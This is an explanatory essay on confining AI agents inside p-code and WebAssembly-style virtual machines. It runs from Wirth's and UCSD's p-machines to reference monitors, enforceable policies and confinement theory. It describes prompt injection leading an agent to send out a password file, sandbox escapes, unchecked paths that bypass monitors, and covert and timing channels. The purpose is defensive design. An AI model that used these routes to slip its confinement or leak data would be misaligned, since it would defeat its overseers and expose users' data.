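# Confining an AI agent's actions with a p-code style virtual machine

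## What a p-code machine is, and where an AI agent would meet it

A p-code machine is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs by reading their instructions in turn and carrying them out. These instructions, called p-code or bytecode, are written for an imaginary computer. (The P stood for "portable" or "pseudo", depending on the group.) Compiler writers took up the technique in the late 1960s and early 1970s because a compiler that produced p-code could stay the same when a new make of computer came along. Somebody only had to write a new interpreter, which was much less work. The University of California, San Diego, built an operating system around one such machine, the p-Machine. Java, Python and WebAssembly, a bytecode that web browsers run, use the same idea.

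The arrangement also matters for security because the interpreter carries out every action for the p-code program, so the program should be able to affect the rest of the computer only in ways the interpreter's author has coded. Security researchers call this aim confinement, which means keeping a program from affecting or informing anything outside what its owner allowed. AI agents now read files, send messages and run code for their users, and several developers have built prototypes that pass some or all of an agent's actions through a small machine of this kind. It is harder than it looks to tell how well this confines an agent, and what effects or information would still get out.

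### A machine with eight instructions

In his 1976 textbook *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*, Niklaus Wirth, the designer of Pascal, published a p-code machine whose interpreter takes up about a page of Pascal. Black Mesa Technologies' *P-code for PL/0 machine* (2011) is a guide to it for students. PL/0 is the cut-down Pascal that Wirth's compiler accepted. The machine has two storage areas. The code area holds the program, which cannot change itself while running. The stack holds all the data, which consists only of whole numbers, and most instructions work on the items at the top.

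Four registers keep track of where things are. P holds the position of the next instruction, I the current instruction, T the position of the top of the stack, and B the place where the current procedure's data begin. The interpreter then goes round a loop:

1. Fetch: copy the instruction at position P into I, and add one to P.
2. Decode: look at which of the eight instructions it is, and pick the matching piece of code.
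3. Execute: run that code, which changes the stack, the registers or both.

Each instruction has two numbers. The first, the level, is the number of enclosing procedures the interpreter must go outward to find a variable or procedure. Many instructions don't use it. The second is either a value, an address, or an operation number.

| Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| LIT 0 a | Puts the number a on top of the stack |
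| OPR 0 a | Performs operation number a: arithmetic, a comparison, or the return from a procedure |
| LOD l a | Copies a variable to the top of the stack |
| STO l a | Moves the number on top of the stack into a variable |
| CAL l a | Calls the procedure that starts at instruction a |
| INT 0 a | Raises the top of the stack by a cells, to make room for variables |
| JMP 0 a | Continues from instruction a |
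| JPC 0 a | Removes the top number and, if it was zero, continues from instruction a |

Three instructions are enough to add 2 and 3:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | empty |
| LIT 0 2 | 2 |
| LIT 0 3 | 2, 3 |
| OPR 0 2 | 5 |

The 2 in the last line is the operation number for addition. The interpreter lowers T by one, making the cell that holds 2 the top of the stack, and then adds the 3 just above it to that cell. A complete program would need one more instruction, OPR 0 0, which returns from the outermost procedure and sets P to zero, ending the loop.

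None of the eight instructions refers to a file, a network, a screen or a clock. Black Mesa Technologies states that the machine has no input or output, and suggests that a program leave its answer at an agreed place on the stack. But Wirth's interpreter printed each number as STO stored it, presumably so that students could see something happen. A program could therefore write to the terminal even though the machine has no instruction for writing. The list of instructions doesn't show this, so a reader would have to find it in the interpreter's code.

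### How authority gets in

The program inside the machine is usually called the guest, and the system the machine runs on is called the host. To do anything useful, the guest needs a way to request things from the host, and such a request is called a host call.

The textbook chapter *The P-Machine* keeps Wirth's eight instructions and adds only three operations to OPR to let programs communicate with the user at the terminal. Operation 14 prints the top of the stack, 15 starts a new line, and 16 reads a number that the user types. For operation 16, the interpreter raises T by one and runs Pascal's ordinary `Readln` to fill the new cell.

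Suppose someone added an operation 17 that deletes the file whose number is on top of the stack. Every guest could then delete files, whatever the machine's other instructions were. So the host calls, and any checks inside them, determine what a guest can do. How much each call allows matters as much as how many calls there are, because a single call that runs any command on the host would let a guest do nearly anything. Similarly, under the WebAssembly core specification, a program can do input and output only by calling functions that the surrounding software supplies.

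Ordinary programs work the opposite way. On Linux or Windows, a program inherits the permissions of the user who started it and can open any file that user can open. This is ambient authority, meaning permission a program has only because of who runs it, not because someone granted it for the task. WASI's *Security*, a documentation page for a standard set of WebAssembly host calls, compares the two models. A guest under WASI starts with no outside access. In the first version of the standard, the host may give it an open directory at the start. The guest can work with the files there but cannot ask for a different directory.

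In such a case the host hands over a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026), which presents a bytecode machine for agents, notes that the idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. The file numbers of the imaginary operation 17 would not be capabilities, because every value in Wirth's machine is an integer and a guest can compute any integer. A guest holding file 4 could try file 5. To prevent this, either the host has to keep its own table of what it has given to whom, or the machine needs a separate kind of value that no arithmetic can produce. Turn uses the second method. A program receives an opaque handle in place of a password or access key, and cannot convert the handle to text or print it. The host looks up the real key only at the moment of the outside call.

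All of this depends on the interpreter doing what its author meant. The trusted base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. For Wirth's machine, the trusted base is the interpreter's page of Pascal, the compiler that translated it, the operating system and the processor. Every host call adds its own code to the trusted base.

### What an agent does

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, joined to software that can act. The developer gives the model descriptions of tools, such as one for reading files and one for sending messages. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, ordinary software performs the operation and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes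 the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic's documentation for agent developers also describes a point where a developer's code can intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. That point can serve as an execution boundary, a place where software can refuse an action, provided that every action passes through it.

Such a point is needed largely because of prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent obeys as if it were an instruction. A model receives both its user's request and the contents of a fetched web page as text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the page as an order. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a subtle injection partway through a multi-step task leads to an unauthorised tool call. If the agent's tools run with the user's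 ambient authority, whoever wrote the planted text may be able to use all of that authority.

### Two places to put the machine

One design treats the code that an agent writes as the guest. Monperrus's *wasm agent* describes a coding agent from August 2026 that has no shell, the general-purpose command runner most coding agents rely on. To compute anything, the model must write a program in Rust, call one tool to translate it into WebAssembly, and call another to run the result. The guest can reach only the directories listed in that last call. Willison's *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* applies the same design to Python, using a small Python interpreter that runs inside WebAssembly and can call selected host functions.

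The machine covers only part of what such an agent does. In Monperrus's prototype, the tools for reading and editing files are ordinary host software that bypasses WebAssembly. The list of directories also comes from the model. Monperrus argues that prompt injection can at worst get code running inside the sandbox, but an injected model could also request a wider directory, and something other than the WebAssembly engine has to refuse. Monperrus's answer is that a supervising program can reject any directory outside the task's workspace, because the request is a plain field in a log, so safety depends on that supervisor as well as on the machine.

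In the other design, the agent's tool calls are the instructions. Wen and colleagues built Arbiter-K, a system in which the model only proposes actions. Software turns each proposed tool call into a record that classes it as reading, writing or executing, and labels it for confidentiality, trustworthiness and risk. A rule-based program, the kernel, checks the record before the call runs. In one of their samples, the proposed command would read a system's password file and send it to an outside address. A rule blocks the command because its record combines high confidentiality with low trustworthiness.

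Each of these instructions does far more than one of Wirth's. OPR 0 2 adds two numbers, while Arbiter-K's TOOL_CALL runs an entire external function. A rule about sending files to strangers is much easier to write for whole actions than for additions and jumps. But checking the instruction doesn't by itself contain the tool once it is running. The tool is ordinary software with whatever authority its process has, unless somebody also sandboxes it.

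The two designs can be combined. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent submits a short program with loops and conditions. The program runs in a WebAssembly sandbox and can reach the outside only through one operation, CALL. Each CALL must be labelled as reading or changing data, and the host checks the label against its own record for that service. The system was built mainly for speed, since one program replaces many network round trips, but it is structured like a p-code machine with a single host call.

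The model's own computation happens outside the machine, wherever the machine is placed. Kizito's Turn, for example, has an instruction called Infer for consulting a model. When the machine reaches Infer, it suspends the program, sends a request to the model through the host, and waits. It then checks that the answer has the declared form, such as a number where the program expects one, and by default asks up to three more times if it does not. An answer that passes this check may still be false, or may be what a planted sentence told the model to produce. A p-code machine can confine only the effects of a model's output, and only where that output passes through the machine.

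### Three ways out

The most obvious way out is a flaw in the machine. A flaw that lets a guest act on the host other than through permitted host calls is called a sandbox escape. In Wirth's interpreter, the address in a STO instruction can run up to 2047, but the stack has only 500 cells. The interpreter doesn't itself check that the address falls inside the stack, and relies on Pascal's checking of array bounds. In a faithful copy written in a language without such checks, a guest could write into the host's memory. Larger machines have more places for such flaws, partly because many of them translate bytecode into the real processor's instructions for speed, which makes the translator part of the trusted base. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes more than twenty years of bugs in Java's sandbox, including memory errors in the support library written in C. Java also lets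 programs call native libraries, which bypass the sandbox.

Even a perfect interpreter would leave channels that the machine does not model. A guest with no host calls can still send a message through its running time, by stopping at once to signal a zero and looping for a second to signal a one. Anybody with a clock can read it. This is a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Timing can also leak a secret unintentionally, and WebAssembly's *Security* lists timing attacks among the problems that its design does not remove. Other unmodelled routes are more direct. The security guarantees of *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, hold only if three software adapters are the sole paths to models, tools and storage. According to its limitations section, agents in real deployments may already have credentials or direct access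 to files, which would let them bypass the boundary.

The remaining way out is through permitted calls, and it needs neither a bug nor a hidden channel. An agent that handles somebody's mail needs to read it and send it. Neither call is dangerous by itself, but together they let the agent forward private letters to a stranger if an incoming message persuades the model to do so. Wen and colleagues make the general point that individually harmless tools can create a vulnerability in combination. The interpreter carries out every instruction correctly here, so fixing bugs in it would not prevent the harm. Somebody has to decide which calls the agent should have for this task, and with which arguments and data. *AgentKernel* assumes a correct policy throughout and leaves open who should write it.

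## What the p-System manuals show about protection

The p-Machine of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) ran a complete operating system with an editor, a compiler and the users' own programs, whereas Wirth's textbook machine ran small exercises. Its manuals describe, often down to the individual instruction, how p-code programs reached the disk, the printer and one another. The UCSD designers were not designing for security, so the manuals give a fair idea of how much protection a p-code design provides by itself. However, an interpreter may have made checks that its manual leaves out.

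### A computer for each student

IBM's *Internal Architecture Guide for the UCSD p-System Version IV.0* (1982), which SofTech Microsystems produced, includes a short history of the system. Kenneth Bowles taught UCSD's introductory programming course on a large shared computer. It was slow when busy, and students got little hands-on use of it, partly because it stored sensitive information. In late 1974 a group of students under Bowles began writing a version of Pascal for microcomputers. On these machines, each student could buy a floppy disk and keep the system and their own programs on it.

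This removed most of the need for protection. A faulty program could ruin its author's disk, but the machine held little that belonged to anyone else.

P-code suited small computers because it was compact. UCSD adapted it from a design by Urs Ammann in Zurich, aiming to keep the compiler and program files as small as possible and accepting that programs would run more slowly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Java's Forgotten Forebear*, Bowles also wanted a program written for one computer to run unchanged on a completely different one. The students had a p-Machine working on a PDP-11 minicomputer by early 1976. Soon after the Z80 microprocessor came out that July, they wrote an interpreter for it, and the system's text editor, which they had already compiled to p-code, ran on the first attempt.

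The p-System was usually a computer's whole operating system. On the IBM PC, starting the machine loaded the interpreter, which ran an operating system that was largely p-code. The p-System could also run as a program under another operating system, though it is unclear how common this was in the early years. In UCSD's installation instructions (1978) for computers with CP/M, a popular operating system of the time, the user starts CP/M first. But IEEE Spectrum reports that SofTech later turned down Bowles's proposal to offer the p-System on top of other operating systems.

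### One path to the devices

When UCSD moved the system to a new processor, it wanted to rewrite the interpreter and as little else as possible. It also wanted only one interpreter per processor, although computers with the same processor had different disks and printers. UCSD's *Introduction*, the first chapter of a guide to the system's input and output software, describes a solution with three levels and a fixed way of calling from each level to the next.

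Suppose a Pascal program prints the word HELLO with a WRITELN statement. The request goes through these steps:

1. The compiler and the operating system turn the statement into a call to a procedure named UNITWRITE. Its main parameters are a device number (6 for the printer), the address of the data in memory, and the number of bytes.
2. The program makes this call with an ordinary p-code instruction. In UCSD's earlier versions this was CSP, "call standard procedure", followed by the procedure's number. In IBM's version it is a call to the kernel, the part of the operating system that always stays in memory.
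3. Routines that belong to the interpreter, written in the real processor's machine code, check the parameters. They also do small conversions, such as adding a line feed after each carriage return.
4. These routines call the BIOS (Basic Input/Output Subsystem), the layer written for the particular hardware. For a printer they pass it one byte at a time.
5. The BIOS operates the printer and returns a completion code, which the program can look up afterwards.

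This layout is attractive for confining a program. No p-code instruction accesses a device, so all of a program's requests pass through step 3, in code that the program's author didn't write. A check added there would cover every p-code program, whatever language it was written in. The system was also synchronous, so a program had to wait for each request to finish and could not run ahead of the check.

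UCSD's checks detected errors but didn't test whether a program had permission to act. IBM lists nineteen standard completion codes, including ones for a bad device number, an invalid block number and a full disk, but none for a program that lacks permission. The closest is the code for an attempt to write to a protected disk, which depends on the disk and not on which program is writing.

Programs could also skip the first step. *The Pascal Level*, the next chapter of UCSD's guide, describes UNITREAD and UNITWRITE, which programmers can call directly. Every program uses the same fixed device numbers, such as 1 for the console, 4 for the first disk and 6 for the printer. A program that only needed to print could therefore write to the disk by using 4 instead of 6. The imaginary file numbers in Wirth's machine had the same weakness.

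A direct call also bypasses the file system. UNITWRITE addresses the disk by block number, and blocks 0 and 1 of every disk hold the code that starts the computer. A guard that checked file names in the operating system would miss a write to block 0. A guard at UNITWRITE would intercept it, but would have only a device, a block number and some bytes, so it could not easily distinguish a student's essay from the compiler. The point that every request had to pass was therefore too low-level for a useful rule about files. An agent's boundary has the same problem if it operates on disk blocks or network packets. It seems better to check requests while they still name a file or a recipient, and to block any way to make requests below that level.

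UCSD had no reason to block lower-level access. It even offered a mode that reached the physical sectors of the disk, and noted that programs using it would probably need changes to run on other hardware. This was reasonable for portability, because a program that bypasses the standard interface mostly just becomes less likely to run elsewhere. A confinement boundary, however, is meant to stop programs that bypass the interface.

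### A table of references for each segment

A p-System program consisted of one or more segments, which are blocks of code that the system could load and move separately. Programs also used segments from libraries that other people had compiled. The author of a library could not know which numbers other programs had already given to their segments, so each separately compiled unit had its own numbering. IBM describes how this worked:

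1. The compiler puts a list in the program file that pairs each segment number with a name of up to eight characters.
2. When the user starts the program, the operating system finds the segments with those names and builds a table called the environment vector. Entry 4, for example, leads to whichever segment this unit calls number 4.
3. An instruction that calls into another segment contains a segment number and a routine number. The interpreter looks up the segment in the caller's table.
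4. While the called routine runs, the interpreter uses the table that belongs to that routine's segment.

The screen-control library might therefore be number 4 for one program and number 7 for another. A segment can refer only to segments that have a number in its own table. The instructions that read and write another segment's global variables use the same table.

This looks much like a capability list. In many capability systems, the operating system keeps a list of the references a program holds, and the program picks one by its position. The program cannot ask for anything that isn't on the list. But the comparison is modern, and IBM presents the table as a way to link separately compiled code, not as a form of protection.

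The table would have failed as protection in several ways. The operating system filled it with whatever names the program file listed, so a program in effect chose its own references. Entry 1 was always the kernel, through which programs reached the device routines, so every program held the most powerful reference. A program could also tamper with the table, which sat in ordinary memory.

Two instructions made this easier. *CPF* called a routine using an address from the stack instead of a segment number. *SPR* could change the interpreter's registers, including the one that points to the current table. *The p-code system*, a guide to the TI-99/4A home computer version, says that normally only the interpreter uses these registers, but that programs can also use *SPR* and the companion instruction that reads them.

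The idea could still work well for an agent. Code that summarises incoming mail could have a table with one entry for reading mail and none for sending it. The host would have to fill in the table according to the task and keep it in memory that the guest's instructions can't write to.

### A range check that the compiler could leave out

Memory was the more basic problem. In Wirth's machine, the STO instruction names the variable to be changed. The p-Machine's STO, as defined in UCSD's *Pseudo Machine Architecture* (1978), instead takes a value from the top of the stack and an address from just below it, and writes the value to that address. It has no list of permitted addresses. IBM's map of main memory shows the interpreter, the programs' data, the stack and part of the operating system one after another.

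Pascal programs were normally safer than this suggests, because the compiler inserted a separate instruction, CHK, to run before the program used an array index. CHK takes three numbers from the stack and stops the program if the first is not between the other two. Suppose an array has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and starts at address 1000, with addresses counted in words. Suppose also that a faulty program tries to store 7 in element 12. The table shows the stack after each step, with the top on the right.

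| Step | With range checks | Without range checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the array's address and the index | 1000, 12 | 1000, 12 |
| Push the lowest and highest index | 1000, 12, 0, 9 | (no such step) |
| CHK | The program stops with an error | (no such step) |
| IXA: turn the index into an address | | 1012 |
| Push the value | | 1012, 7 |
| STO | | Empty; address 1012 now holds 7 |

Address 1012 might belong to another variable, to a segment table, or to the small area of memory that the operating system shares with the interpreter. Among other things, that area records which key interrupts a program.

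The configuration in the right-hand column was a normal option. In UCSD's *Pascal Compiler* (1978), range checks are on by default, but programmers can turn them off to make a program slightly faster. UCSD strongly advises leaving them on until the program is fully tested. Yet the setting for compiling system programs turns them off automatically, so the software that everything else depended on ran without them. Many of the built-in procedures had no checks either. UCSD (1979) makes range and validity checks the user's responsibility, and warns that some of these procedures may "easily cause the system to die a horrible death".

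No compiler option can remove the checks that are part of an instruction. The interpreter stops a program that divides by zero, and it tests at every procedure call whether enough stack is left. When a program assigns a string, the interpreter always compares the string's length with the size of its destination, but it takes that size from the program. This protects a careless programmer, because the compiler fills in the correct size, but a hostile programmer could write a larger number to defeat the check.

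### Code that no compiler had checked

UCSD Pascal had a built-in procedure, P_MACHINE, that let a programmer put p-code instructions of their choice straight into the compiled program without altering the compiler. IBM's example places the address of a record field on the stack, then the square of a number, and then emits 196, the code for STO, which stores the square in the field. With another address, STO would store the square there instead. IBM warns that the procedure comes with "Absolutely no protection" and recommends extreme caution.

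Removing P_MACHINE from the compiler would not have been enough, because a program file is ordinary data on a disk and any program that can write files can write p-code. IBM describes in detail how the system finds, loads and links a program's segments, but does not mention any step that checks their instructions. A boundary that relies on the compiler to produce safe bytecode therefore confines an agent only if the agent cannot supply bytecode from anywhere else.

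Program files could also contain native code, meaning instructions for the real processor, which programmers could use where p-code was too slow. An instruction called NAT made the interpreter transfer control to the native code that followed. Until control came back, the processor ran the program's instructions directly, without going through the interpreter. On an early IBM PC, native code could operate the disk hardware directly, bypassing the whole path from UNITWRITE to the BIOS.

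Users also lost some control. When someone pressed the break key, the interpreter responded before running the next p-code instruction, which it might never reach if a native routine was stuck in a loop.

Each program file recorded whether a segment contained native code, so the system could have refused it. That check would have been reliable only for files from honest programmers, because whoever made a file could write its record. IBM acknowledges that a programmer could similarly mark a native routine as safe to move in memory, and that the system accepted the mark without checking it.

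### What Java took over and what it changed

James Gosling, the designer of Java, worked with UCSD's p-code as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with James Gosling*, he recalls a group of PERQ workstations whose hardware ran p-code directly. His adviser wanted their software to run on a different make of computer, the VAX, so Gosling wrote a program that translated p-code into VAX instructions. To his surprise, the translated code was better than the output of the VAX's C compiler. Years later he needed a form for distributing programs to many kinds of computer, and the p-code translator became the core of the Java virtual machine's design. He tells much the same story in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of James Gosling, part 1 of 2* (2019), and adds that p-code had problems as well as interesting properties, which led him to think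 about doing it slightly differently.

Java addresses some of the gaps in the p-Machine's protection. A Java program can't go outside the bounds of an array, and Gosling told ACM Queue that this check can't be turned off. When Java loads bytecode, the verifier proves some simple facts about what the code does. The security manager controls whether the program may perform operations such as opening a file.

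Gosling argues that permission checks are pointless unless the rules about memory hold. The p-Machine supports this view, because a permission check at UNITWRITE would have achieved little while any program could overwrite memory, perhaps including the check itself. Sound memory rules are necessary but not sufficient, as the bugs in Java's sandbox show.

### What the box added

Today, the p-System's interpreter can run as an ordinary process under an operating system such as Linux, which gives each process its own memory. A stray STO may crash the interpreter, but it can't change the memory of the user's web browser. If the p-System's disk is a single file on the host, a write to block 0 damages that file, not the real disk. Native code for the host's processor would also stay within the limits of the process.

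All of these limits come from the host. The p-code is unchanged, and inside the box one p-code program can still overwrite another, or the p-System's own operating system. The host's limits are also coarse. A guest that took control of the interpreter would gain the interpreter's ambient authority, and could normally read all of the user's documents. A box under CP/M was hardly a boundary at all, because the 8080 and Z80 processors that CP/M ran on had no memory protection.

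A virtual machine therefore adds to an agent's confinement only where it blocks an action that the host would have allowed, such as sending a message to an address outside the task. If all the limits come from the surrounding process or container, the developer could get the same confinement by running ordinary code there.

### What carries over to an agent

Some of the p-System's features would be useful for this purpose almost as they stand, while others would defeat it.

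| Feature of the p-System | For confining an agent | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One path for all device requests | Keep | Only works if no program can enter below the check |
| A separate table of references for each segment | Keep | The host must fill it in and keep it out of the guest's reach |
| A break between any two p-code instructions | Keep | Lets a person or a supervising program stop the guest |
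| Permission checks on requests | Add | The interpreter checked whether a request was valid, not whether the program was allowed to make it |
| Memory limits that no compiler can leave out | Add | Either every load and store checks its address, or the host inspects code before running it |
| Direct device calls and physical sector mode | Remove | They bypass any rule about files |
| Native code | Remove | It runs without the interpreter |
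| SPR and calls by address | Remove | They let a program get around its table |
| P_MACHINE | Remove | Does little good unless the host also inspects code from other sources |

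## What security theory says an interpreter can and cannot enforce

UCSD's students each had their own floppy disk, so their computers held little that needed protection. The United States Air Force, by contrast, wanted people with different security clearances to write and run programs on one shared computer that held some classified data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, asked what defence would work against a user who wrote programs to get at data they had no right to see. A host that runs an AI agent is in a similar position once the agent has read a planted instruction.

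### The reference monitor

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

- Always invoked: the check happens on every attempt, including attempts by the operating system itself.
- Tamper-proof: no program can alter the monitor.
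- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test the whole of it, and so satisfy themselves that it is correct.

The operating systems of the time were far too large, at 100,000 instructions or more. Nearly all of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole system.

Interpreters looked more promising. Anderson noted that a user who has a compiler gets back a machine-code program and may be able to alter it before it runs. A user whose commands go to an interpreter never handles machine code, which in Anderson's view meets the conditions on tampering and constant checking. But he warned that an interpreter only reduces the threat, because a hostile user can still send it nonsense parameters or interrupt it at awkward moments until a flaw shows up.

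The p-Machine would have failed the tampering condition, because any program could overwrite memory. Wirth's interpreter does well on the size condition because it is only a page of Pascal, but host calls and a translator for speed would make it larger. Anderson foresaw the speed problem and thought software interpretation might be adequate for some applications, but he wanted hardware to do the checking on systems where users could write general programs.

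Constant checking is the easiest condition to get wrong with an agent. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system whose agents run as WebAssembly guests with 18 host functions for things like files, the network and external tools. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through a check. A rebuilt test in July 2026 found 59 paths, only 43 of them with a check, and the author withdrew the claim. All the host functions and tool calls had checks, but the 16 unchecked paths included six ways for ordinary programs to call the operating system directly.

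*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that rules written into the agent's instructions can't serve as a reference monitor, because planted text can override them. A second model that checks the agent has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it reads text that the agent controls.

### Complete mediation and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) drew eight design principles from experience of this kind. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but it deserves careful review.

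Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. It is close to Anderson's "always invoked", but Saltzer and Schroeder point out that the checks must also work during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. An interpreter can identify the guest that made a host call, but it can't tell whether the user's instruction or a sentence on a web page led the model to ask for it, because the request looks the same either way.

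Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that check authority once and remember the result, because the authority may change after the check. A capability is one such remembered result. If the host gives a guest an open directory at the start of a task and the user withdraws permission halfway through, the guest can keep using the directory until the host closes it. So the host needs to track the capabilities it has granted and have a way to revoke them.

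Least privilege means that every program runs with only the privileges it needs to do its job. A short list of host calls is one way to enforce this. It also satisfies the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which the system blocks everything not explicitly permitted. A machine with no operation for deleting files cannot delete them, even if its designer never thought about deletion.

Calls that are individually permitted can still do harm in combination. Anderson advised that users of database query languages should refer to data only by name, have only the functions the application needs, and be unable to build complex functions out of simple ones. A p-code guest breaks the last rule by design, because loops, jumps and arithmetic let it combine host calls freely. The host therefore has to check sequences of calls as well as single ones.

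### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Suppose that an interpreter does meet Anderson's conditions. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules it could then enforce. The result covers any monitor that follows a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done with different data. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule has these features:

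- It judges each run of the program separately.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step.

In symbols, let p(σ) mean that run σ is acceptable. The program obeys the rule if p(σ) is true for every run σ. If p(τ) is false for an unfinished run τ, it must stay false however τ continues. If p(σ) is false for a whole run σ, it must already be false for some finite beginning of σ. Rules with these features are called safety properties, and they roughly require that some particular bad thing never happens.

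Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A narrower version, which forbids sending only after the program has read a secret file, needs a monitor with two states, the first of which is "clean".

| State | Guest reads a secret file | Guest sends a message | Guest does anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Change to exposed | Stay clean | Stay clean |
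| Exposed | Stay exposed | Stop the guest | Stay exposed |

A device like this, which moves between states according to its input, is an automaton. Here it follows an agent's program through a short run:

| Step | What the guest tries to do | State before | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Send "Good morning" to the accountant | Clean | Allowed |
| 2 | Read a public price list | Clean | Allowed |
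| 3 | Read the salary file, which is secret | Clean | Allowed; state becomes exposed |
| 4 | Add two numbers | Exposed | Allowed |
| 5 | Send "See you on Monday" to the accountant | Exposed | The monitor stops the guest |

The violation occurs at step 5, and the monitor needs only one bit of memory to catch it. The monitor also stops a harmless message, because the rule depends on the order of events, not on what the message contains.

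Interpreters suit this kind of enforcement well. A programmer could make Wirth's loop check the automaton before executing each instruction. Schneider noted that this check adds little overhead in a virtual machine and gave Java's as an example. The interpreter can skip the check for instructions that never change the automaton's state, such as addition, as long as the guest can't corrupt the code that decides what to skip. The host can also combine rules easily by running several automata side by side and stopping the guest if any of them rejects an instruction.

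The hard part is deciding what counts as sending. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule means what it appears to mean only if the definition of sending covers them all. On the p-System, printing a page and writing to a disk that somebody else will use would both count. Fetching a web page also counts as sending, because the server receives the requested address. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the choice of boundary determines which operations a monitor can observe and which effects it can block.

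### What stopping a program cannot achieve

A monitor of this kind can't guarantee that anything good will happen. Schneider considered a shop that takes a customer's money. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the shop's program from doing anything except delivering the goods, but the program may halt without delivering them. Similarly, an interpreter can prevent an agent from making a second payment, but it can't make the agent finish its job.

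A monitor can't enforce some real-time limits by stopping the program. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the clock keeps running after the program stops. A monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps instead, and an interpreter is well placed to do so because it already handles the guest's instructions one at a time.

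Some rules are easier to enforce if the monitor can do more than stop the program. Suppose an agent may send a set of invoices only if a manager approves them, and the approval usually comes after the agent has tried to send them. A monitor that has to answer at once must either refuse the request or allow it without knowing whether the manager will approve. *Kairos* (2026) describes an agent monitor that can hold a request and release it later, which lets it enforce strictly more rules than one that can only allow or stop. If the monitor eventually refuses, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise act as if the invoices had been sent. Holding works better for outgoing messages than for file reads and other requests whose results the agent needs before it can continue.

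### Why "reveals nothing" is not such a rule

People often want a stronger guarantee, that a program's output reveals nothing about secrets. No monitor can enforce exactly this rule by checking each run separately. Suppose the secret is either 0 or 1. Each of three programs reads it, branches on its value, and then sends a stranger "yes" or "no".

| Program | Reply if the secret is 0 | Reply if the secret is 1 | What the stranger learns |
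| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-yes | yes | yes | Nothing |
| Always-no | no | no | Nothing |
| Tell | no | yes | The secret |

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Always-yes reveals nothing, so the monitor should allow all its runs. One of these is the run in which the secret is 1 and the reply is "yes".
2. Always-no also reveals nothing, so the monitor should allow the run in which the secret is 0 and the reply is "no".
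3. Tell has only two possible runs, and they are the same as those two.
4. The monitor judges each run separately, so it has to allow both runs of Tell. But Tell gives the secret away.

Handling every instruction, and not just the final message, doesn't help an interpreter here. If the programmer lays out the three programs in the same way, the matching runs are identical instruction for instruction. The programs differ in the branch that was not taken.

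Schneider made the point in another way. If all four combinations of secret and reply can occur, the stranger can't work out the secret for certain from the reply. If we remove the two combinations in which the reply doesn't match the secret, the stranger can. Removing runs can never break a safety property, but here it creates a leak. This is slightly alarming because a monitor removes runs when it stops a program.

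*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of rules about whole sets of runs, with secure information flow as a leading example. The host could check some such rules by analysing a program before running it, because it could then examine both branches. One technique is to treat two copies of the program as a single system, give them different secrets, and prove that their outputs always agree. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends this technique to a larger class of rules. It might work for a short program that an agent has written, but it is much harder to see how anyone would apply it to the language model that chooses the agent's next action.

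### Enforcing a stricter rule instead

Schneider gave a good reply to this argument in a footnote. A monitor can enforce a different rule that is a safety property and also rules out the leak. The two-state automaton enforces one such rule. If a program sends nothing after it has read the secret, its messages can't depend on the secret, whatever the program does internally.

Taint tracking is a finer version of the same idea. The machine marks data by origin and carries the mark through every computation that uses the data. In the run above, a total computed from the salary file would carry the mark and "See you on Monday" would not, so the monitor could refuse the total and allow the greeting.

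Tell shows why marking data is not enough by itself. It replies with the fixed word "yes" or "no", and only the choice between them comes from the secret. The machine therefore has to mark everything the program does as a result of a branch on marked data. This rule stops Tell, but it also stops Always-yes, which is harmless. If outsiders can see that the machine has stopped the program, the refusal itself may reveal information.

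How much harmless work this blocks depends on how often harmless programs look like harmful ones. With a language model they often do, because anything it writes after reading a secret could depend on that secret. A strict tracker would have to mark all of that output as secret, which brings back the rule "no sending after reading". Developers who use taint tracking for agents therefore have to be careful about what they include in each call to the model.

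### How much can get out through a permitted answer

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, looked at leaks from the customer's side. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence. If it leaks the data, there will usually be no sign of it. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

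- Storage channels: the program writes something that an outsider can later read, such as a file or a message.
- Legitimate channels: the program hides the data in an output that it has to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels: the program signals through a side effect, such as how heavily it loads the computer.

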